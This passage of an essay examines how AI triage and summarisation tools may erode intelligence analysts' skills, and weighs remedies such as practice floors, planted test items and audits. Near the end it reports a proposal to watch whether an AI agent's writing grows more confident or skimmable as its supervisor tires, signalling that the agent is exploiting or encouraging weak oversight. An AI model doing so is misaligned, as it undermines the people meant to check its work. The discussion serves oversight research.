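People who asked the assistant only about concepts scored nearly as well as those without AI and were the fastest of the three high-scoring groups. Those who generated code and then asked questions about it otherwise worked almost exactly like those who delegated everything. People who kept asking the assistant to fix things had the worst results in both time and learning.

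These groups are very small, and nobody assigned people to them. The two who scored 86% may have been unusually curious or able, and might have done well whatever they used. The table is only weak evidence that telling a beginner to ask follow-up questions would help. The overall difference between the AI users and the rest is more reliable, because the assistant was assigned at random.

More than half of the participants also had at least seven years' programming experience, and they were learning one new library rather than a profession. The people without AI scored higher at every level of experience, so experience did not obviously protect those who used it. But the session lasted about an hour, and participants were told to work as fast as they could and earned the same flat fee whether or not they learned anything. Someone who expects to use a library for years has more reason to study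 it.

Goedecke, a software engineer, raises further objections in *How does AI impact skill formation?* He points out that half of the AI users spent most of their time retyping code the assistant had written. Without these people, he says, the AI users were 25% faster. He also questions the choice of GPT-4o, which was already an old model. A better assistant might have saved more time, but it might also have left people with fewer errors to learn from.

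Goedecke objects that people who learn less from each task may still learn as much overall if they do more tasks. With AI users scoring 50% and others 67%, by this crude measure an AI user would have to complete about a third more tasks to keep up. He isn't sure that this happens, and suspects that nothing quite replaces working through code by hand. In intelligence work, the benefit of doing more tasks would depend on whether the extra tasks were different. An analyst who covers two ports instead of one might learn something new about shipping, but reading another hundred machine summaries of the same port would probably add little.

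Matthew Beane's earlier fieldwork, published in 2019 as *Shadow Learning*, followed apprentices in a real profession for much longer. He spent two years comparing traditional and robotic surgery at five sites and drew on interviews about training at 13 leading American teaching hospitals. In traditional surgery, trainees did more of each operation as they improved, which worked well. In robotic surgery they had a much smaller part, and only a minority became competent.

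The trainees who succeeded had often bypassed the approved training. They specialised early at the expense of general skills, rehearsed on their own and operated close to the limits of their ability with little supervision. The hospitals were still training surgeons, so a count of trainees would not have shown the problem. An intelligence agency could similarly fill every junior post and still produce few analysts who could work alone. Its beginners would also find it harder to practise in their own time, because they can't take intercepts home.

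### Did the routine work teach anything?

Supporters of automation can reply that much entry-level work taught nothing. A beginner who has converted a thousand dates into the agency's format is unlikely to learn much from the next thousand. Another extension of Ide's model includes routine tasks that involve no meaningful contact with the expert and pass on no skill. In the model, automating these tasks makes production more efficient without harming learning, and learning may improve if automation also frees some of the expert's time.

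Telling which tasks teach beginners is hard. An analyst learns the clerk's habits by reading his complaints, but a manager who watched a beginner do this for a day would see only drudgery. An agency could automate formatting and transcription fairly confidently, since a beginner can still read the transcripts. It should be more cautious about automating first reading, because the lessons come from comparing many calls, most of which are useless on their own.

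Another reply is that AI can do the teaching. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 software developers at Microsoft about what AI let them do that they could not do before. About 45% described doing familiar work faster, and 37% described work that had been beyond their reach. Some said they had learned new skills with AI.

These are people's own impressions, and the airline pilots described earlier were badly wrong about their flying. But in Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the people without AI felt that they had learned more, and they did score higher on the quiz. Being able to do a task with AI doesn't mean that someone has learned it. Shen and Tamkin cite a study by Wiles and colleagues in which AI helped consultants without technical training do data science. The researchers compared the AI to an exoskeleton because the consultants lost the extra ability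 when they lost the tool.

Choudhuri also warns that AI can supply skill faster than it can reliably judge its own work, so developers have to keep supplying that judgment. Beginners are the least able to do this. At the port, an AI tutor could patiently explain shipping documents or an unfamiliar dialect at any hour, which few senior analysts would do. If it gave a plausible but wrong explanation of why the customs official never complains, however, a beginner would have no reason to doubt it.

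Evidence from the workplace doesn't yet establish how well AI teaches. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains that controlled studies can measure learning but are small, while records of how millions of people use AI don't show what they have learned. The paper does not conclude that AI is eroding learning on a large scale. Based on the trials, it suggests that the outcome depends on how people and software divide the thinking. This matches the pattern among Shen and Tamkin's AI users, and it means an agency can't judge a training tool by how often recruits use it or how much they produce.

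### Hiring of junior workers

An agency can improve its teaching only if it has beginners to teach. Ide reviews several studies of whether employers are hiring fewer beginners. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that firms that adopted generative AI reduced junior employment by 9% relative to firms that did not, and they found no effect on senior employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a relative decline of 16% for early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, but no fall among senior workers.

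Both figures are comparisons with other firms or occupations, so they don't mean that one junior worker in ten or one in six lost a job. If junior employment were growing elsewhere, slower growth could account for part of the gap. Both studies tried to account for other economic trends. Researchers have also reported fewer entry-level vacancies in exposed white-collar occupations, and similar displacement in Britain.

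Other results are less consistent. Johnston and Makridis found that employment and wages rose for younger workers as AI spread, though Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the study's data may be too coarse to reveal the problem. In Brazil, AI seemed to displace young people in administrative jobs while helping those in production. A Danish study found that many people used chatbots and that their tasks changed, but with little effect on earnings. Overall, some loss of junior office jobs seems likely, at least in the United States, but the evidence doesn't show how much less young people are learning.

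These studies also don't show what intelligence agencies are doing, because budgets and political decisions heavily influence government hiring. Agencies might even benefit for a while if good graduates apply to them after private firms turn them away. Later, agencies could have fewer experienced people to recruit from outside, including engineers who can tell whether a triage program is working.

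### Hiring and training at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) lost staff in the Trump administration's 2025 cuts and was hiring again by June 2026, according to Nextgov's *Want to join NGA?* (2026). AI therefore can't explain all the recent changes in the agency's workforce. The NGA's website lists a workforce of about 14,500, including contractors, but it is unclear how many people left. The cuts also affect training directly if they removed people who would have been mentors.

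Rear Admiral Michael Baker, the agency's associate operations director, said that every new recruit must now prove some ability in AI and data management. Recruits and existing staff must also take training in both. Baker uses an AI agent at work and hopes it will eventually help train him.

The entry requirements may change further. CyberScoop's *Spy agency officials say job loss anxiety, moving fast ‘safely’ among top* reports that NGA expects to take three to five years to adapt its workforce and computer systems to AI. Sasha Muth, NGA's deputy director of human development, said the agency would spend much of 2026 deciding when and how analysts should use AI and reassessing the qualifications for entry-level jobs. Earlier, when it announced its chief AI officer, NGA described a plan to train and certify everyone who codes or uses its AI for geospatial intelligence.

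At the same event in April, Muth also said her biggest fear was that the agency would lose a lot of expertise within five years, having "automated so many of the things that have helped those individuals" understand their tradecraft. The fuller quotation in DefenseScoop's *NGA taking cautious approach to AI adoption in human resources* (2026) shows that she was talking about human resources staff, not imagery analysts. But Muth is responsible for developing the agency's workforce, and she thinks people learn a job partly through the tasks that software is taking over. The same reasoning applies at least as strongly to interpreting images, which takes longer to learn.

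Jay Harless, who heads human development at NGA, said that the agency would never use AI for some work, such as final assessments and decisions. This protects senior analysts' jobs but not necessarily those of beginners. Some of the people the agency is recruiting now will be making final assessments in 2040, and they will need some way to learn how before then.

Training in AI will help recruits understand what a program can and can't do. But if the findings of the programming study by Dissanayake and colleagues also hold for image analysis, skill at interpreting images will help recruits more in catching the program's mistakes. In their reported remarks, neither Baker nor Muth said how many images a new analyst will interpret without the software.

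## Do practice requirements, planted test items and changed workflows help?

An agency could adopt a practice floor, a rule that analysts must do a set amount of work without the software in each period. It mainly addresses loss of skill, though an analyst who reads the port's calls by hand once a week will also know more about what is happening there. US regulators have had similar rules for airline pilots and reactor operators since the 1970s and 1980s.

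### Practice floors for reactor operators and pilots

*Conditions of licenses*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires each operator of an American power reactor to do the job for at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter. Operators who fall short must complete 40 hours of shift work under a colleague's direction before they resume. Those hours include a full tour of the plant and the handover procedures between shifts, so operators update their knowledge as well as refresh their skills. At research reactors and others that don't produce power, the minimum is four hours a quarter. Gan and Gan report that operators also take an operating test and practise certain abnormal events every year.

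The Code of Federal Regulations' *Pilot qualification* requires airline pilots to make at least three takeoffs and landings every 90 days in the type of aircraft they fly. They may do this in an approved simulator. A pilot who misses the deadline must make three more supervised by a check pilot, including one takeoff with a simulated failure of the most critical engine. The check pilot can demand further manoeuvres before certifying that the pilot is fit to fly.

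Neither rule requires anyone to work without automation. A reactor operator can fill the quota by supervising automatic systems, and a pilot can use some automation in all three landings. If an agency copied the reactor rule unchanged, an analyst could comply by reading machine summaries for 56 hours a quarter. A useful minimum practice requirement for analysts would have to list the tools to switch off. The analyst at the port might go through one day's calls in the original language, choose the ones that matter, and only then compare them with the software's choices. This would give the analyst feedback, and some of the disagreements would turn out to be the software's mistakes.

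In January 2013, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) urged airlines to give pilots more opportunities to fly by hand. But *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), a report by the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, found that the FAA had no way to determine how often pilots did so. Officials estimated that automation was in use 90% of the time, but no industry-wide analysis supported the figure.

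The auditors visited nine airlines. Only two had analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot. Two discouraged flying by hand in normal conditions, and one of those allowed it only in "low-threat" environments, which its managers said their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in. A pilot who examined others for the FAA told the auditors that most "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can" during tests, to reduce the chance of a mistake.

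An intelligence agency could measure practice more easily, because its software can record when an analyst switches it off. But Gan and Gan point out that counting course hours doesn't establish that anyone has learned anything. An analyst could spend the required practice hours on the easiest calls, so the agency would also need to test what its analysts can do without the software.

The evidence that minimum practice requirements work is indirect. Gan and Gan cite simulator tests by Ebbatson and colleagues, in which how well airline pilots flew manually was related to how much they had flown recently. Haslbeck and Hörmann found much the same. But keen pilots may both practise more and fly better. Gan and Gan also concede that no study they cite shows whether changing the amount of practice changes how well people later detect errors unaided.

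The time a practice requirement would take is easier to work out. Seven 8-hour shifts a quarter come to 224 hours a year, about 62% of the 364 hours that Deloitte projected an analyst could save. For a team of ten, that is 2,240 hours, or roughly one full-time job. The real loss would be smaller, since an analyst sorting calls by hand still finds useful intelligence, only more slowly. But Deloitte's figure is a maximum, and if the software saved an analyst only 200 hours a year, the requirement would take more time than the software freed.

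Requiring at least four hours of practice a quarter, as research reactors do, would take 16 hours a year, or about 4% of the projected time saving. Nobody has shown how much practice an analyst needs. Analysts who follow fast conversations in a rare dialect probably need far more than 16 hours a year, though those who read typed documents in their first language may not.

### Exercises built on past cases

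Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. If managers found that laughable, she wrote, they must provide practice on a simulator instead.

An agency could use its archive as a simulator. An instructor might give analysts the intercepts from the weeks before a known event, along with whatever the software flagged at the time, and ask them when they would have raised the alarm. Only the instructor would know what the software had missed. In a day or two, the analysts could work through a kind of failure they might otherwise meet once in ten years.

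Bainbridge thought that a very primitive simulator could teach a plant's basic behaviour. Still pictures could also teach operators to recognise some faults, but not those that appear only as a change over time. The summary of the brigade that went quiet looked normal on any single day, so an exercise based on that case would have to release the calls day by day.

She also warned that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training should teach general problem-solving strategies instead of set responses. Exercises drawn from an archive have a similar limit, because they can only include misses that somebody eventually discovered.

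Gan and Gan cite research by McGaghie and colleagues in which simulation with deliberate practice taught specific clinical skills better than traditional training did. They add that someone has to check, for each task, whether the exercises cover the range of cases that people meet in routine work.

The results from aviation are less encouraging. The Inspector General's report describes a 2013 NASA study that presented pilots with abnormal events, some in the predictable form typical of airline training and some less predictably. The study found that pilots' practised responses might not carry over well to real flights. Analysts who know they are in an exercise, and that the software has therefore missed something, will look harder than they would during normal work.

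### Test items in the ordinary work

An agency can avoid that problem by hiding the tests among the day's real material. A planted test item has an answer that the organisers know and the person doing the work doesn't. It shows whether people are still paying attention and makes signals less rare, which may stop people from becoming too reluctant to report them. The idea is older than airport security. Schwaninger and Wales quote the psychologist Broadbent, who noted in 1964 that people had often suggested something similar for radar operators and industrial inspectors.

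Airports now use planted test items on a large scale. While a screener looks at an X-ray of a passenger's bag, the software occasionally adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb. The screener presses a button to report the object, and the system immediately shows whether it was a test. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the added image. In the European Union, screeners who score too low must have extra training.

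Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, which 728 screeners at one European airport took over four years. The software added a threat to about 2.9% of bags. The researchers wanted to know how many tests it takes to tell good screeners from poor ones. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people and not luck. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has reliability

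kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

About 100 tests gave a reliability of 0.7, enough to compare groups. Fifty tests would give an estimated 0.54, and 200 would give 0.82. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 before a score has consequences such as compulsory retraining. When average scores rose above 90%, it took nearly twice as many tests to reach a reliability of 0.7, because the tests had become so easy that they no longer separated screeners well.

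The scores also predicted how well screeners did when auditors tried to smuggle real objects past them. Screeners passed 79% of nearly 1,200 covert tests. The odds of passing were almost 50% higher for each standard deviation increase in a screener's score on the planted images. By that estimate, if one screener would pass 79% of the tests, another who scored one standard deviation higher would pass about 85%.

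This is good evidence that planted items measure attention and skill, but not that they improve either, because the study had no comparison group working without them. Scores rose over the four years, but the screeners may have come to recognise the images. They also did better on the planted images than on the real objects. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that some images look artificial, which could undermine the method. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who meet threats only as planted images may relax once the system indicates that an object wasn't a test, so they want airports to keep running covert tests as well.

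Bainbridge thought that artificially raising the rate of computer failure would be a mistake, because operators would stop trusting the system. She cited no experiment on this, but the reasoning is sound. Her objection doesn't apply to airport screening, because a planted gun makes the passenger look dangerous without making the X-ray machine look faulty. Similarly, an agency could add a fake call to an analyst's list of flagged items without making the software look bad.

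Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in an AI agent's output to see whether its supervisor notices, which is closer to what Bainbridge warned against. Suppose the software makes a serious omission in one of every 1,000 summaries, and the agency plants errors in another 30 of every 1,000. An analyst who couldn't tell them apart would think the software makes errors about 30 times as often as it does, and might start redoing everything by hand. The agency could correct that impression by revealing each planted error as soon as the analyst had dealt with the summary, but the analyst would then learn that nearly every error is a test, and might take the real one less seriously.

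Planted tests can also accumulate slowly. An analyst who checks 200 flagged calls a day, 2.9% of them planted, would see about six tests a day and reach 100 in less than a month. At the same rate, an analyst who checks ten summaries a day would need well over a year. An agency could still use the summary tests to compare teams or track an office's performance, but it couldn't fairly judge individuals for a long time.

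Fake intelligence also carries a risk that fake guns don't, because an analyst who believed a planted call might ring a colleague within minutes, and the false information could reach a report. The system would have to reveal the test as soon as the analyst flagged the call, and remove every planted call the analyst missed. Writing believable calls would also take time, because someone who had listened to the clerk for years would know the voice was wrong.

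Planting items in the software's input may be more useful. Mitchell and colleagues suggest testing agents as well as people, for example by asking an agent to summarise a file deleted for the test and checking whether it reports that it can't. An agency could feed the triage software 100 old calls known to be important, with the names changed. If the software discarded five, the estimated miss rate would be 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 11%. Analysts wouldn't have to read any discarded items to learn this. But the estimate would apply only to the kinds of call that somebody thought to plant, so it wouldn't reveal that smugglers had invented new code words.

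### Breaks, rotation and shift limits

Planted items can show that someone's attention has slipped, and shorter sessions are meant to prevent this. Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, splitting long tasks into shifts for several people, and rotating between different kinds of work.

American airport screeners spend no more than 30 minutes at a time on the X-ray, with about an hour between sessions. Speed, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *Determining the Optimal Time on X-ray Analysis for Transportation Security Officers*, write that it is unclear where this limit came from. People usually justify it by citing the research that began with Mackworth's clock. But the signals in those experiments typically vanished within a second or two, so someone whose attention lapsed could not look again. A screener can stop or reverse the belt and re-examine the bag.

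Results from tasks that resemble baggage screening vary widely. Speed and colleagues cite evidence that inspectors searching for weeds from the air got worse over several hours, while inspectors testing for flaws at their own pace detected them equally well throughout four hours. They planned to have about 240 screeners search bags for two hours without a break, to find out when performance falls and whether it falls at the same time for everyone.

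The European limit on continuous screening is 20 minutes. Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020), in *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, call it a precaution without a clear empirical basis. They tested screeners for an hour on simulated bags, giving one group a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes of work. Performance did not fall in either group, and the breaks made no difference to detection. The breaks did reduce distress, which is a good enough reason to allow them.

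Intercepted calls wait until the analyst is ready, as bags do for the screener, so an agency has little reason to copy a 20- or 30-minute limit. But an hour-long experiment can't show that a whole day of checking is harmless, and the students who worked with simulated drones got worse well after the first half-hour.

Rotation adds little work if people move between jobs that someone has to do anyway. Airport screeners, for example, do other checkpoint duties between X-ray sessions. But analysts who moved from one port to another every few weeks would keep losing their knowledge of who was who. One option Mitchell and colleagues suggest is to rotate people between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task, which would avoid this loss. An analyst could check the software's flags for one port in the morning and read the same port's calls without the software in the afternoon. The afternoon's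 work would also count towards a minimum practice requirement.

### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

People who see a machine's answer before forming their own tend to agree with it, which psychologists call anchoring. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that supervisors record their own view first. The agency would then have a record of what they thought before the software could influence them, and could later compare their judgment and the software's with what happened.

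At the port, an analyst might write down a 60% chance that a storm delayed the cargo before opening the machine's draft. Judging first would also keep the analyst choosing between explanations, which Wickens and colleagues suspected helps people remember a situation. The analyst would still have to decide what to do when the software disagrees. If the software is usually right, an analyst who sticks to the first judgment will make the result worse.

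A bigger problem is that someone has to go through the material before judging it. A summary of forty calls saves time because the analyst doesn't listen to all forty. If the analyst had to judge the calls before seeing the summary, listening to them at two minutes each would take 80 minutes, and the summary would save no time.

In a small study reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked 12 people with experience of marking to oversee an AI system that had graded 82 student answers. The participants had 20 minutes, or about 15 seconds an answer. Most began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their grades with the system's. They found this duplication inefficient, and some felt frustrated, bored or useless.

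Afterwards, participants preferred to check only some answers, such as those with full marks or none, where they expected the AI to do worse. One participant, who concentrated on students the AI might wrongly fail, had a better experience than others in the same group. Faas and colleagues collected opinions and designs but didn't count the grading errors that people caught, so the study can't show that selective checking works. It suggests that a rule requiring people to judge every answer first would be unpopular. Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence that users may dislike systems that reduce overreliance.

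An agency could instead require analysts to judge first on one randomly chosen summary a week. Or it could have them spend two minutes each morning writing down what they expect to hear, which requires no extra listening. Mitchell and colleagues also propose short questions at important moments, such as "what evidence would change your mind?" An analyst who had to answer that about the storm might realise that a call about clear weather would count against it. If the question appeared on every item, though, people would probably answer it as mechanically as Bainbridge's operators filled in their logs.

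### Reading what the software discarded

Analysts never see the items the software discards, so an agency would have to sample them, mainly to estimate how often the software goes wrong. Reading 200 items a day at a minute each would take one analyst about 730 hours a year, twice what Deloitte expected the software to save. If ten analysts shared the work, each would read 20 items a day and spend about 73 hours a year.

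How an agency presents the sample could matter as much as its size. Analysts who know that the software discarded an item will expect it to be worthless, so the agency could mix discarded items with flagged ones and hide the software's ranking of each item until the analyst has judged it. The agency could also include every port in each week's sample, since a purely random sample might skip one for months.

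Faas's participants would probably prefer to check items they suspect are wrong. That may find more errors per hour if their suspicions are good, but an agency couldn't use those checks to estimate the software's overall error rate, and they would miss failures that nobody suspects. An agency could have analysts choose half of the sample and draw the rest at random.

Mitchell and colleagues propose comparable audits for AI agents, in which reviewers compare an agent's account of its work with the raw record of what it did. For a machine summary, reviewers would check the original calls for anything the summary omitted.

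### Untested proposals for AI agents

Mitchell and colleagues' paper sets out a position and reports no trials of its own. Many of its remedies come from research on other kinds of automation, but it presents two as new proposals:

- Tracking whether supervisors ask for more information when the stakes rise. One who has stopped asking questions has probably stopped reviewing.
- Tracking whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its supervisor shows signs of fatigue. That could mean the agent is adapting to weak oversight, or encouraging it.

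They also suggest watching for people who spend less time on each review but approve as much as before. This would be easy to record but ambiguous. An analyst who now takes one minute over a summary instead of four may have stopped reading carefully, or may have learned where that program usually goes wrong. Planted errors could help distinguish the two.

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data to evaluate staff. It could also stop working once people know about it. If managers reward long reviews, analysts can leave a summary open without reading it.

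### The combined cost

The table adds up one possible programme for a single analyst working 220 days a year. Apart from the reactor operators' hours, the amounts are invented.

| Measure | Amount | Hours a year | Share of Deloitte's 364 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided work | Seven 8-hour shifts a quarter | 224 | 62% |
| Exercises on past cases | One day a quarter | 32 | 9% |
| Planted items | Six a day, one minute each | 22 | 6% |
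| Judging first | Forty calls a week, two minutes each | 59 | 16% |
| Reading discarded items | Twenty a day, one minute each | 73 | 20% |

Together these would take 410 hours, more than the software is supposed to save. But the exercises, judging first and reading discarded items could all count as unaided work, which would reduce the total to 246 hours, or about 68% of the saving. The people who prepare the exercises and planted calls would need extra time.

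An agency that can't do that much could begin with the measures that serve several purposes. An hour spent reading a mixture of flagged and discarded calls, with the ranking hidden, keeps the analyst in practice, updates their knowledge of the port and tests the software. Spending the same hour finding planted errors in summaries teaches them less about the port, because the errors are fake.

### What official guidance requires

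The guide from Dstl gives eight principles for bringing AI into intelligence analysis. It recommends that agencies let the people who use a system help decide how to evaluate it, and ask from the outset how they will know whether it is working. It also recommends studying the cues and decision points behind analysts' judgments. Such a study would help anyone deciding what a practice requirement should cover. None of the principles sets a minimum amount of unaided work, calls for planted test items or tells analysts to make their own judgment before seeing the software's. The guide includes a question about what measures could manage the effects of tiredness and alertness on analysts' work, but does not answer it.

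When an agency asks analysts how demanding their work is, Dstl says the agency should promise that nobody's performance is under review, and keep that promise. This would be hard to reconcile with planted tests, because they measure performance. An agency could report only team results, which would also make sense because each analyst would see only a few tests.

The European Union's AI Act goes further for high-risk systems, requiring organisations to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Gan and Gan note that the Act doesn't specify how those people should stay competent once AI does the routine work. The Act also exempts systems used only for national security.

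It is unclear whether any intelligence service has adopted these remedies. In the public remarks described earlier, CIA, NSA and NGA officials did not mention a minimum amount of practice, planted tests or a rule that analysts make their own judgment before seeing the software's. Agencies may have internal rules that they don't publish. NGA's certification plan comes closest to a public requirement, but a certificate in using the software wouldn't show that an analyst can still interpret an image without it.
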